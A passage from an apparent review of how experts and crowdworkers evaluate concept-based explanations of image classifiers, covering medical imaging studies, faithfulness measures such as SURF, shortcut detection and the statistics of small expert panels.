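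Experts also know which features matter. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes an earlier audit that combined computer-generated variants of images with dermatologists' judgement to examine five skin classifiers. The classifiers responded to pigment patterns in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the image's colour balance. Anyone might notice that the colour balance had changed between two variants, but it takes medical knowledge to say that the change should not affect the diagnosis.

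In an odd-one-out test, this second kind of knowledge can lead to wrong answers. Suppose the concepts listed for a lesion include "hair across the lesion", and the photograph does show hair. A dermatologist asked "Which concept does not belong?" may well pick the hair, because it has nothing to do with melanoma. She would be criticising the model's choice of evidence, but the tester would record the concept as false. It is safer to ask "Which of these can you not see in the photograph?" A tester who also wants to know which concepts matter would need to ask that separately.

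### What experts bring with them

Experts trained in different places may use the same word differently. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) points out that erythema, the medical term for reddened skin, often looks purplish on dark skin. A dermatologist who has mostly seen light skin may expect red and reject "erythema" as the odd one out. A colleague with more experience of dark skin would accept it, so whether the explanation passed would depend on which of them judged it.

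The paper also looks for concepts that dermatologists may have missed when they labelled SkinCon, by checking whether an image's dermatologist-reviewed caption mentions a concept that its labels mark as absent. A mismatch is a reason to recheck the label, but doesn't prove it wrong. Experts can also miss concepts in this way when they judge images in a test.

Experienced people also tend to see what is typical. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* uses a baseline that happens to imitate this habit. For a concept $k$ and an image with disease $d$, the baseline score is

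$$r_{k,d} = \frac{\text{labelled images of disease } d \text{ that have concept } k}{\text{labelled images of disease } d}$$

If dermatologists had marked "scale" on 80% of psoriasis images, the baseline would give scale a score of 0.8 on every psoriasis photograph, regardless of what the photograph shows. A dermatologist who recognises psoriasis at a glance and has 30 more questions to answer may also rely on what is typical of the disease instead of checking the photograph for each concept.

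A tester could apply this baseline to the odd-one-out questions by picking the option with the lowest share. If the baseline finds the intruder about as often as the experts do, their answers are weak evidence that they checked the photographs. The baseline needs labels, but these can come from another collection that covers the same diseases and concepts. Unlike a control group that answers without the image, it takes none of the experts' time.

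Experts may also have a stake in the result. The annotators in the dermatology benchmark study received co-authorship instead of payment. That probably did little harm when the question was whether two photographs showed the same object. It would matter more in a test of a new explanation method, where a co-author knows which result would help the paper. Someone who has worked on the model may also know which concepts it tends to score low, even if the scores are hidden.

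### One radiologist marks MedCBR's reasoning

*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents MedCBR, a system that detects breast cancer. A vision model predicts a diagnosis and a set of concepts, such as "spiculated margins" (edges with spikes radiating outwards). A language model then receives both, along with a summary of BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast images and grading the suspicion of cancer. The language model is instructed to assume that the diagnosis is correct and explain it.

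A radiologist with specialised training in breast imaging evaluated 20 cases. Another investigator had drawn them at random, and the radiologist didn't know the biopsy results or the mix of cases. The rubric had three parts:

| Part | What it measures | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Concept interpretation | Whether the text explains each predicted concept correctly under BI-RADS | Share of concepts explained correctly |
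| Concept integration | Whether the text combines the concepts coherently and resolves conflicts between them | From 1 (no contradictions) to 0 (entirely inconsistent) |
| BI-RADS category | Whether the final category follows from the guideline | 1 if correct, 0.8 if wrong but on the right side of benign or malignant, otherwise 0 |

Harmanani and colleagues applied the same rubric to general-purpose and medical vision-language models, which received the image and the guideline but no concept predictions. These are the results for breast ultrasound, with detection rates from a larger set of images:

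| Model | Cancers detected | Benign lesions recognised | Interpretation | Integration | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCBR | 82.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 86% |
| MedGemma | 35% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5VL | 30% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 | 33% | 70% | 17.5% | 15% | 0% |

Qwen2.5VL missed most of the cancers and identified none of the benign lesions, yet its reasoning received almost full marks. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that a model that interprets the image poorly can name whichever concepts give the simplest explanation, so it has no conflicting evidence to reconcile.

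The rubric allows this because it doesn't cover whether a concept is visible. The statement "spiculated margins suggest cancer" interprets the concept correctly even if the lesion in the picture has a smooth edge. MedCBR's 95.4% therefore shows that its language model interprets BI-RADS terms correctly, but it isn't evidence that the vision model found the right ones. An odd-one-out question about the same lesion would require the radiologist to check the edge in the picture.

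In *DermoGPT* (2026), dermatology experts compared AI-written reports on 900 skin cases with the images. They gave each report a mark from 0 to 5 for whether the clinical features it described, such as colour and border, agreed with the image. They marked the soundness of the reasoning separately, so a fluent report couldn't make up for invented features. But because one mark covers all the features in a report, a 3 may mean one serious error or several small ones, and it doesn't show which feature was wrong, whereas an odd-one-out answer at least identifies a concept.

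### One radiologist scores six kinds of explanation

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, compared concept-based explanations with other kinds. A radiologist with more than ten years' experience scored explanations of 60 chest x-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Each x-ray came with explanations from six methods:

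| Method | What the radiologist saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM | Highlighted regions | Mostly 0, sometimes with highlights outside the lungs |
| CXR-LLaVA | A written radiology report | Fairly good on healthy scans, often low on cancer |
| XCBs | Five concepts that the model learned from reports without expert input | Often 2 or 3 on cancer, lower on healthy scans, where it named abnormalities that weren't there |
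| XpertXAI | Two concepts from a list that a radiologist chose | 3 on every healthy scan and most cancer scans |

XpertXAI is the study's own concept bottleneck model. The radiologist's only criticism was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules. By convention a nodule is at most 3 cm across and a mass is larger, a distinction few laypeople would have noticed.

The study is good evidence that the highlighted regions were poor explanations, since no radiologist would look for lung cancer outside the lungs. The comparison between the two concept-based models is less reliable. Rafferty and colleagues mention "our expert radiologist" both when they describe building the concept list and when they report the evaluation. If this was the same person, XpertXAI used the judge's own vocabulary. Hiding the name of the method wouldn't have helped much, because the judge could easily tell two familiar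 terms from a list of five learned ones.

List length also favoured XpertXAI, because a longer list is more likely to contain a mistake. For one x-ray with a mass at the root of the lung, XCBs correctly listed the mass but also listed consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), which wasn't there, and scored 2. XpertXAI listed only "mass" and "irregular hilum". The perfect scores on healthy scans are even weaker evidence, because XpertXAI's only concept for a healthy chest is "unremarkable", which does little more than repeat the diagnosis.

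Rafferty and colleagues also compared the models' concepts with those in the written reports for 3,590 x-rays. Recall, the share of the reported concepts that a model found, was similar: 0.88 for XpertXAI and 0.85 for XCBs. Precision, the share of a model's concepts that were in the report, was 0.77 for XpertXAI and 0.59 for XCBs. This much larger sample supports the radiologist's complaint about false concepts in XCBs, although list length may account for part of the precision gap too.

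### Four birders rank explanations

In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) tested their method, CoReX, with people who know birds. CoReX finds concepts in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier and learns logical rules about how they are arranged. For example, a rule for teapots may be that the spout is to the right of the handle.

Three people with training or experience in identifying birds and a professional bird photographer judged 64 explanations after a short practice session. Other experts had helped prepare the material. Half of the explanations were for sparrows and half for blackbirds, and each comparison was between similar species. The participants ranked four kinds of explanation by how useful they were for telling the species apart: a heatmap, a verbal rule, the two combined (the CoReX explanation), and the official description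 of the species. They ranked the combined explanations and the official descriptions above the heatmap or the rule alone.

The combined version predictably did well, since it contains everything in the heatmap and the rule. The success of the official descriptions is more informative, because they come from a bird guide and contain no information about the classifier. The participants were asked what helps to distinguish the birds, and they favored accurate descriptions of the birds. Their ranking is therefore not evidence that CoReX identified the features the classifier used.

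Finzel and colleagues ran separate tests on other images. The rules gave the same class as the network in at least 98.6% of cases. The researchers also switched off the concepts in the rules, in addition to those CoReX had judged irrelevant. On test images of faces with normal or scrambled features, the network's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On teapots and vases the score didn't change, so the network evidently didn't need the concepts in the explanation to classify those images.

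The birders agreed fairly well about sparrows but hardly at all about blackbirds, with Krippendorff's alpha at 0.70 and 0.18 respectively (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Finzel and colleagues conclude that experts clearly preferred the combined explanations. That conclusion seems too strong for the blackbirds, because the order of preference depended largely on who was asked. With four people, it is hard to tell whether the blackbird explanations were confusing or one participant had different tastes.

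### Clinicians as judges in 51 studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models. They searched five databases up to November 2025 and narrowed 9,305 records down to 51 studies. Of these, 37 tested heatmaps or other methods that show which parts of the input mattered, and only six tested concept-based explanations. The review describes three of the six in some detail:

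| Subject | Clinicians | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound in six hospitals | 46 | They judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about 75% of cases |
| Prostate MRI | 7 | Positive results for understanding, trust and accuracy in scoring lesions |
| Gastroenterology | 5 | They found concept-based explanations more clinically relevant than heatmap-style ones |

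The prostate study contrasts with two other studies of the same task, which each tested heatmap-style explanations with ten radiologists. In one, the radiologists rated the explanations poorly, and in the other, the explanations did not improve lesion detection. Ud Din and colleagues take this as a sign that the type of explanation matters, but note that the studies differ in design and size. The concept-based explanations were also interactive, and that alone may have helped.

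All three findings favour concept-based explanations, but they concern usefulness, understanding, trust and preference, not how often the named concepts were really in the image. A clinician can find a list of landmarks useful even if one landmark is wrong. In another study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood explanations better than they did, which is a reason to prefer questions that have right and wrong answers.

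Small panels are normal in this field. The number of participants ranged from 1 to 118, with a median of 10, and 65% of the studies had ten or fewer. The study with 118 tested people without medical expertise, according to the review. Ud Din and colleagues rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians, including the prostate and gastroenterology studies above, as having a high risk of bias, however good its design. They based the threshold on questionnaire research, where a measure of consensus stabilizes at about ten experts, and on interview studies, where new themes stop appearing after about 12 people, but they call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary.

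In eight of the studies, one to three specialists only looked at the explanations. In one of these, *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), two board-certified radiologists independently examined heatmaps for individual concepts and agreed that the highlighted regions matched. But the researchers had scaled the colours by the concept scores, with warmer colours for concepts in which the model had more confidence, so the radiologists could see the model's confidence while they judged the concepts.

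### What one to ten experts can establish

A single expert is enough to find an obvious fault. If a radiologist reports that a heatmap highlights an area outside the lungs, anyone can check the heatmap, so a second opinion would add little. One expert can also go through a list of concepts and mark the false ones for the developers to investigate.

What one expert can't show is whether colleagues would agree. Suppose that one dermatologist in five uses "atypical pigment network" more narrowly than the rest. A panel of $n$ dermatologists, drawn at random, has a chance of $1 - 0.8^n$ of including at least one of them. The opposite case is a panel that agrees unanimously. If a share $s$ of the profession would disagree, the chance that none of them is on the panel is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of dissenters that a unanimous panel could plausibly have missed:

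| Experts on the panel | Chance of including someone from a 20% minority | Share of dissenters that a unanimous panel could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 49% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |

Even if ten experts all accept a concept, a quarter of their colleagues might still reject it. Real panels provide weaker evidence than the table suggests, because researchers usually recruit from one or two hospitals, where people have learned from the same teachers. Five dermatologists from five cities therefore provide better evidence than ten from one department.

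Three to five experts can still reveal which concepts are unclear, because disagreement needs only two people, but they are too few to give a precise overall score. If individual experts' scores typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, the mean of ten experts estimates the profession's average to within about 7 points, but the mean of three only to within about 25. A panel of three could therefore show that a model scoring 90% beats one scoring 30%, but probably not that it beats one scoring 80%, unless the same experts judge both models and nearly all prefer the same one.

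Adding more experts to a panel does not correct mistakes that most experts share. Harmanani and colleagues describe an ultrasound case from MedCBR in which the radiologist who originally read the scan had graded the lesion as probably benign. The system's explanation indicated a high suspicion of cancer, and the biopsy showed that the system was right. A biopsy can settle a dispute about a diagnosis, but not one about whether a concept such as "indistinct margins" applies. For concepts, the independent judgement of several experts is about the best standard available.

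## What agreement with experts leaves unmeasured

Suppose that dermatologists find the intruder in 90% of the questions about the skin-lesion model, and the controls show that they needed the photographs to do it. The developers conclude that the model's explanations are good. For that to follow, all of these statements have to be true:

1. The listed concepts fit the photographs better than the intruders do.
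2. The listed concepts are in the photographs.
3. Each concept got its high score because of the feature it names.
4. The model used the listed concepts to reach its diagnosis.
5. The list leaves out nothing that mattered much to the diagnosis.
6. The weights attached to the concepts are right.
7. People who read the explanation make better decisions.

The dermatologists' answers directly support only the claim about fit. They also suggest that the listed concepts are present, if the intruders were hard to spot. The answers don't test the remaining claims, which concern the model's computation or the people who will use it, because the dermatologists saw only a photograph and four concept names.

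### What a concept score can contain

Saralajew and colleagues trained models to score 112 concepts in pictures of birds, froze the scores and fitted a weighted sum, called a probe, to predict the species from the scores alone. With a network that uses the whole picture, the probe was right 72% of the time. Another network computes each score from a patch 33 pixels wide, so the score for "striped breast" can't depend on the background or the bird's overall shape. With that network, the probe's accuracy fell to 43%. With patches of 17 and 9 pixels, it fell to 32% and 16%.

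For comparison, the best classifier given the crowdworkers' per-image labels identified 37.5% of the species. Scores that contained only what the concept names express should give a similar accuracy, so much of the information behind the 72% probably comes from elsewhere in the picture. The 29-point gap is only a rough measure of this. The labels are noisy yes-or-no judgements, and a network may legitimately detect finer differences. Small patches also make concepts harder to recognise (concept accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4% with the 33-pixel patches), and the two networks may differ in more than patch size.

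A model that recognises the species and looks up its usual concepts can still pass the expert test. In most photographs of Savannah sparrows the chest is visible and striped, so an ornithologist agrees with the list even if the model used only the head. Saralajew and colleagues found signs of this in the patch-based model, where they could trace every score to the patch that produced it. After training on species labels, 80% of the scores for head concepts came from near the head, but only 18% of the scores for body concepts came from near the body. Training on per-image labels changed the figures to 59% and 46%. Test photographs in which the chest is hidden would expose some of these errors.

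Scores can also carry information in their exact values. A model might score "white throat" at 0.90 for a photograph of one species and 0.96 for a photograph of another, although the throats look the same. Both photographs would produce the same question, but the final classifier could use the scores to tell the species apart. The random concepts of Schmalwasser and colleagues are the extreme case. If the network's activations vary in only $m$ independent directions, the final classifier can recover the activations exactly from $m$ random scores.

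Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much information sits in the exact values by rounding the scores to yes or no. They did this for a standard bottleneck model and for a concept embedding model, whose final classifier also receives an internal code for each concept:

| Model | Training labels | Model's own species accuracy | Probe on the scores | Probe on the rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
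| Concept embedding | Per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Standard bottleneck | Per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Standard bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

With per-image labels, the concept embedding model's accuracy in identifying birds was 15 percentage points higher than its concept scores can explain. The extra information was in its internal codes, which a list of concepts doesn't show. Rounding the scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by another 13 points. With species labels, rounding made almost no difference because the yes-or-no pattern is enough to identify the species.

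Their blurring test supports the same conclusion. When they blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the concept embedding model's score hardly changed, but its predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the concepts could not have told why the prediction had changed. The patch-based model's score dropped by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which seems much better, but most of that drop came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135.

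Such extra information is not always a defect. Saralajew and colleagues accept that when a concept list is incomplete, a model may need information from outside the list to be accurate. They object to attributing that accuracy to the concepts before checking where it comes from.

### Whether the model used the list, and with what weights

A test question lists the concepts with the highest scores, but a concept's effect on the diagnosis also depends on its weight. Suppose "blue-whitish veil" has a score of 0.81 and a weight of 0.2, and "ruler beside the lesion" has a score of 0.45 and a weight of 3. The veil adds 0.16 to the total for melanoma and the ruler adds 1.35. Only the veil is listed, so dermatologists confirm it without ever seeing the ruler. A tester can reduce this problem by ranking concepts by score times weight.

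An explanation can match the picture without describing the model. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) trained models on simple artificial pictures, such as red and green shapes, to control which features the models relied on. One feature pointed to one answer in the training pictures and to the opposite answer in the test pictures. A method that only correlated the contents of the test pictures with the right features of the output got the direction of that feature's effect right in 18% of 60 trials. Their method, which finds a direction for each concept in the model's activations and measures how the output changes along it, was right in 92%. The features were plainly visible in the pictures, so a viewer would have had no reason to prefer one method's concepts to the other's.

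Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, examined methods that find unnamed concepts in a trained network and report how important each one is. Their measure, SURF, adds up exactly what the explanation contains:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, p_{ik}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $i$ in the image, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its stated importance. SURF compares the result with the network's output. One of its two error figures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. If the network gives melanoma 0.9 and a harmless mole 0.1, and the explanation yields 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3.

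The measure was tested on an explanation built from the network's own final weights, which is perfect by construction. When its importances were replaced with random numbers, the error rose from 0 to 0.862. An earlier measure reported perfect faithfulness both times because its calculation doesn't include the importances. Even with random importances, the explanation's sum ranked the network's top class first 97.5% of the time. Matching the network's top class is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation's importances are meaningful.

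Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods on photographs of objects, with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. *CRAFT*, whose concepts did well in Fel and colleagues' example-intruder tests, had an error of 0.878, although its sum agreed with the network on the top class 90.6% of the time. People can evidently find concepts coherent even when the concepts and their stated importances don't add up to the network's output.

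The assessment of *CRAFT* is somewhat harsh, because CRAFT finds each class's concepts using only images of that class, while SURF also counts errors on all the other classes. Someone who just wants to know why the network answered "chainsaw" may not care about errors on other classes. But a user who wants to know why the answer was melanoma and not a harmless mole needs an explanation that covers both classes.

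When Kumar and Ahuja lengthened the lists of concepts, only two of the methods improved steadily, and both levelled off. Those two also rely on a leftover component that has no interpretation and can't appear in an explanation, so even their longest lists are incomplete.

The weights in an explanation can also match the model's and still be medically wrong. In the study by Furby and colleagues, doctors made 93 changes to the concept scores of a skin-lesion model. Of these, 44 switched a concept between present and absent, but only 14 changed the suggested diagnosis. The corrected concepts generally matched the dataset's labels at least as well as the original ones, but the model's diagnoses did not become more accurate. Furby and colleagues infer that the model weighs concepts differently from doctors. That is plausible, although changing two or three of 22 concepts might not alter a diagnosis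 even if the weights were sensible.

### Faithful explanations that experts would reject

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, trained a network to classify endoscopy images as normal or abnormal, and it was right on 95.3% of test images. They then applied concept relevance propagation, which traces the output back through individual channels of the network, and found that instruments in the picture counted towards "normal". Instruments are not a sign of health, so they suspected that the network had learned a spurious correlation in the training images.

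In a test that cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into others, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly, from 94.9% to 96.7%. Both changes would be expected if a tube pushes the network towards predicting "normal".

A second method, based on concept activation vectors, had scored only polyps as important and the instrument concept as insignificant, as a doctor would hope. Of the five gastroenterologists who reviewed the explanations, three liked these scores, which missed the fault, and two liked the heatmaps that revealed the instruments. Their main complaint about the heatmaps was that they were complicated, so the doctors weren't rejecting them for exposing the fault.

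Janizek and colleagues report a similar case in chest x-rays. They used a model to separate normal from abnormal images, and one of its most important concepts was "wiring". The images that best matched this concept showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. Janizek and colleagues describe no image edits for this concept, so the evidence is weaker than for the endoscopy model.

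A radiologist asked which concept does not belong may reject "wiring", just as the dermatologist in the previous section might reject the hair. The test would then mark the concept as false even though the explanation accurately describes a bad model. With the safer question, which concept is not visible, the explanation would pass, but nobody would notice the model's shortcut unless the tester also asked which concepts should matter.

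### Choosing models or explanations by agreement

Suppose developers use expert agreement to choose among 100 models. Fifty are sound, 30 rely on a shortcut that their explanations list, and 20 rely on a shortcut that their explanations leave out. If experts reject every explanation that mentions a shortcut, 70 models remain, and 20 of those are faulty. The share of faulty models has dropped from 50% to 29%, but none of the remaining faults appears in an explanation.

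The result is worse when the 100 candidates are different explanations of one model, because choosing the explanation experts like best does not change the model. In the endoscopy case, this choice could have meant keeping the polyp scores and discarding the heatmaps, while the network still used instruments as a sign of health.

Removing a concept that experts dislike has a similar weakness. If developers delete "instrument" from a bottleneck model's list and retrain it, the scores of the other concepts may still shift slightly when a tube is in view, and the final classifier can learn to use that shift. Agreement with experts would then improve even though the model still used the tube as a shortcut.

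One of the gastroenterologists pointed out that networks don't necessarily process images as doctors do, so a mismatch can lower a doctor's trust in a model that is right. Selecting models for agreement would also discard any that rely on a useful sign doctors don't yet know about. Image edits can show that a model depends on an unfamiliar feature, but only patient data can show whether the feature is medically meaningful.

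### Whether the explanation helps anyone

Accurate, readable concepts may still not improve decisions. The email experiment by Bogani and colleagues found no significant overall gain from adding concepts to the model's answer. In their other experiment, 342 people without special training told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows:

| Help from the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
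| Species only | 79% |
| Species and concepts | 82% |
| Species and concepts that participants could switch on or off | 83% |

Both versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, while the species alone was not significantly better than no help. But neither version was significantly better than the species alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the concepts added anything for the average participant.

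About a third of the participants who had the switches never used them. Leaving these people out raised the group's accuracy to 86%, just significantly above the 79% for the species alone. More careful people may have been more likely to use the switches, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out the same kind of participant in the email experiment brought no such gain.

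Participants usually did not correct the model when it was wrong about a concept. They changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts in the bird task and 22% in the email task, compared with 5% and 9% of the correctly detected ones.

Furby and colleagues also tested 104 laypeople, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with advice from a bottleneck model. Its concepts were facts about the cards that anyone could check, such as the total of the player's hand. When players adjusted concepts using sliders, their moves matched the model's advice 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% otherwise. Their accuracy was not significantly higher than that of players who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or who had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195). The higher agreement figure is based on only about 60 moves. With the weaker of the study's two models, which was wrong on almost one test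 case in five, closer agreement would also mean following some wrong advice.

Players who saw concepts without sliders did somewhat better. With the stronger model, they chose correctly 91.0% of the time, against 84.6% for players who saw only the advice. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042) but would not have been in the usual two-sided test.

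Bogani and colleagues criticise the study for its small groups of 13 and for giving players continuous sliders to represent true-or-false facts. They also note that all the doctors in its skin-lesion experiment saw concepts and could change them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of having a model's help. Neither team has shown whether concepts that pass an expert test help experts. To test this, researchers would need to compare doctors who see only the diagnosis with doctors who also see the concepts.

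### Pairing the expert test with an intervention

Defenders of the test can reply that it checks a necessary condition, though not a sufficient one. If a user reads "irregular streaks" and acts on it, the streaks have to be there, whatever the model computed. Bogani and colleagues likewise conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people can easily identify them. Kumar and Ahuja recommend combining their own faithfulness measure with an analysis of whether people can interpret the concepts.

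A faithfulness measure can miss wrongly named concepts, as the skin-lesion experiment by Janizek and colleagues shows. Their method identified "purpura", which is bleeding under the skin, and "tattoo" as concepts that a multimodal model relied on. The images that best matched these concepts showed blue and purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The model did depend on something, but the names were wrong. A dermatologist would immediately reject "purpura" as a label for an inked lesion.

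After spotting ink in the images, Janizek and colleagues confirmed that it affected the model's output by adding blue and purple dots to pictures of plain skin. The dots raised the model's probability of "malignant" on darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but on lighter skin only when it didn't.

A combined test of the skin-lesion model could use the same photographs for both parts. The dermatologists answer the odd-one-out questions first. Then an image editor retouches the streaks in a photograph to look like ordinary skin and, in a second copy, retouches an area of the same size that has no streaks. If $s_{\text{target}}$ and $s_{\text{control}}$ are the scores for "irregular streaks" in the two edited copies, the effect of the streaks themselves is

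$$D = s_{\text{control}} - s_{\text{target}}$$

If the score is 0.74 in the original, 0.70 after the control edit and 0.20 after the streaks are removed, $D$ is 0.50. The corresponding average in the blurring test in the opening section was only 0.017. The tester should report $D$ separately for each concept or body part, because an average can hide failures like the one with the birds' heads.

The tester also needs to know whether the concept affects the diagnosis. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) describes two ways to find out by changing the model's internal activations: add a tiny amount of the concept, or remove it completely, and measure the change in the output. Together with the experts' answers, this gives four possible results:

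| | Changing the concept changes the diagnosis | Changing the concept has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experts see the concept | The concept is present and the model uses it | The concept describes the photograph but doesn't explain the diagnosis |
| Experts don't see the concept | A false or misnamed concept drives the diagnosis, as with "purpura" and the ink | The concept is false and misleads readers, but doesn't affect the diagnosis |

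The expert test and the intervention test have to cover the same concepts. If 82% of the listed concepts pass the expert test and 60% pass the intervention test, the share that passes both could be from 42% to 60%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

Kumar and Ahuja warn that tests based on deleting concepts can mislead, because it is often unclear what a concept's absence should look like, and a network may behave unpredictably on images or activations unlike those in training. The control edit addresses part of this problem. The dermatologists can help with the rest by checking a sample of the edited photographs to see whether the streaks are gone and the skin still looks natural.

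It also makes sense to edit features that no explanation listed, because an odd-one-out question can't show that a model depends on a feature left out of the question. Rulers, hair, ink and instruments are common examples in medical images. Storås and colleagues needed only a set of cut-out tubes to measure the effect of tubes in their images.

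## Ratings, prediction tasks and language-model judges compared

Researchers who lack concept labels rarely use odd-one-out questions. They more often ask people to rate concepts or to predict what the model will do, or they give the job to a language model. These methods differ in cost and in the faults they can reveal:

| Method | Task | Output | Cost of one judgement | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
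|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out question | Pick the concept that doesn't belong | Right or wrong | About $1.25 of an expert's time | A listed concept that is absent | A visible feature that the model shouldn't use |
| Rating | Say how clear or relevant a concept is | A number on a scale | About $0.10 for a crowdworker | A muddled concept | A clear concept in the wrong explanation |
| Prediction task | Predict the model's output on new inputs | Share of correct predictions | Far below a cent with a language model, much more with a person | An explanation that doesn't convey how the model behaves | A misnamed concept that still helps prediction |
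| Language-model judge | Any of these tasks, without a person | Same as for the task | Usually below a cent | Depends on the task | Errors that the judge shares with the explained model |

The figure for experts assumes $150 an hour and 30 seconds per question.

### Ratings of clarity

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) present an image classifier whose output is an exact sum of contributions from concepts that it learned without labels. They showed 38 volunteers the ten images that scored highest for a concept and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable and consistent it was. The study covered 200 of the classifier's concepts and, as a baseline, 60 individual channels of the underlying network. The volunteers rated the concepts much higher than the channels.

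Each of the 200 concepts had two versions, one with the relevant pixels highlighted and one without, and no volunteer saw both. Highlighting raised the ratings of concepts from the network's early layers by about half a point on average, and by 2.5 points for one concept, upward-facing curves. These gains are uncertain because only about four people rated each version. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also plot the effect only for concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlights. Some of those concepts probably scored low because they happened to get strict raters, and others would have rated them higher even without highlights.

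*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of a vision model that names its own concepts. Crowdworkers saw the five strongest images for a concept, with the relevant regions marked, and rated its consistency from 1 to 5. Five people answered each of 1,000 questions. Each answer took about 15 seconds and cost $0.10, so the ratings cost about $500 before fees. The raters found more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent.

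Wittenmayer and colleagues included 92 control questions with images from unrelated concepts to catch careless raters, and they excluded everyone who rated a control above 3. This rule also excludes careful raters who give generous scores. Because it guarantees that the remaining control ratings are 3 or lower, the controls can no longer be used to measure how far real concepts score above random ones.

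Both studies used each concept's strongest images. They therefore measure whether a concept is clear, not whether it belongs in a particular explanation, as example-intruder tests also do.

### Why a rating has no right answer

An odd-one-out question has a correct answer and a known chance level, both of which a clarity rating lacks. If a dermatologist rates "blue-whitish veil" 4 for clarity, nothing in the test can show that she is wrong, and her 4 may mean the same as a colleague's 3. An average rating of 3.8 can't be compared with chance, so a rating study needs a baseline, such as the network channels in the *FaCT* study.

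Asking people to choose doesn't by itself make their answers checkable. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) showed people two explanations of the same image and asked which was more useful, to avoid the problem of differing scales. The explanations came from three concept bottleneck models and covered 300 images of birds, everyday objects and scenes. Three people, mostly students, judged each of the 900 pairs and could also call the two explanations equally good or equally bad.

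All three raters agreed on only 31% of the pairs, and on 12% no answer had a majority. These counts imply a Fleiss' kappa of at most 0.25, far below the 0.69 for the philosophy students who did word intrusion. People who disagree about which explanation is more useful may both be right, because they may value different things, but if two dermatologists pick different intruders, the tester can check which concepts are in the photograph.

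Ratings record information that a single choice loses, such as which of the listed concepts an expert doubts. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 would show that she doubts the third. Ratings also work when every listed concept is bad, and they don't depend on a well-chosen intruder. A tester can get some of the benefits of both methods by asking the expert to rate the listed concepts after she has picked the odd one out.

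### A shortcut that raters didn't penalise

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people notice when an explanation shows that a model relies on something irrelevant. The 59 participants saw photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The explanation consisted of five other photographs that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five showed the same distance to the tracks as the original, for instance, the AI had apparently used distance, whereas only two or three matches suggested that it hadn't.

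Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100:

| Feature | Average rating when all five images matched | Average rating when only some matched |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| The person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background was irrelevant to the danger, so a model that relied on it should have received lower ratings. It did not, even though an instruction video had warned participants that overly similar images could mean the AI would fail in new situations. Only five of the 59 participants rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher, while 14 preferred the same background and 40 showed no clear preference. When the action matched but the distance varied, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, rewarding the AI for apparently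 using the background instead of something relevant.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants, when asked whether the AI should be using the feature, instead answered the easier question of how much the feature matters for danger. This seems plausible, but the participants were novices, and railway safety experts might react differently.

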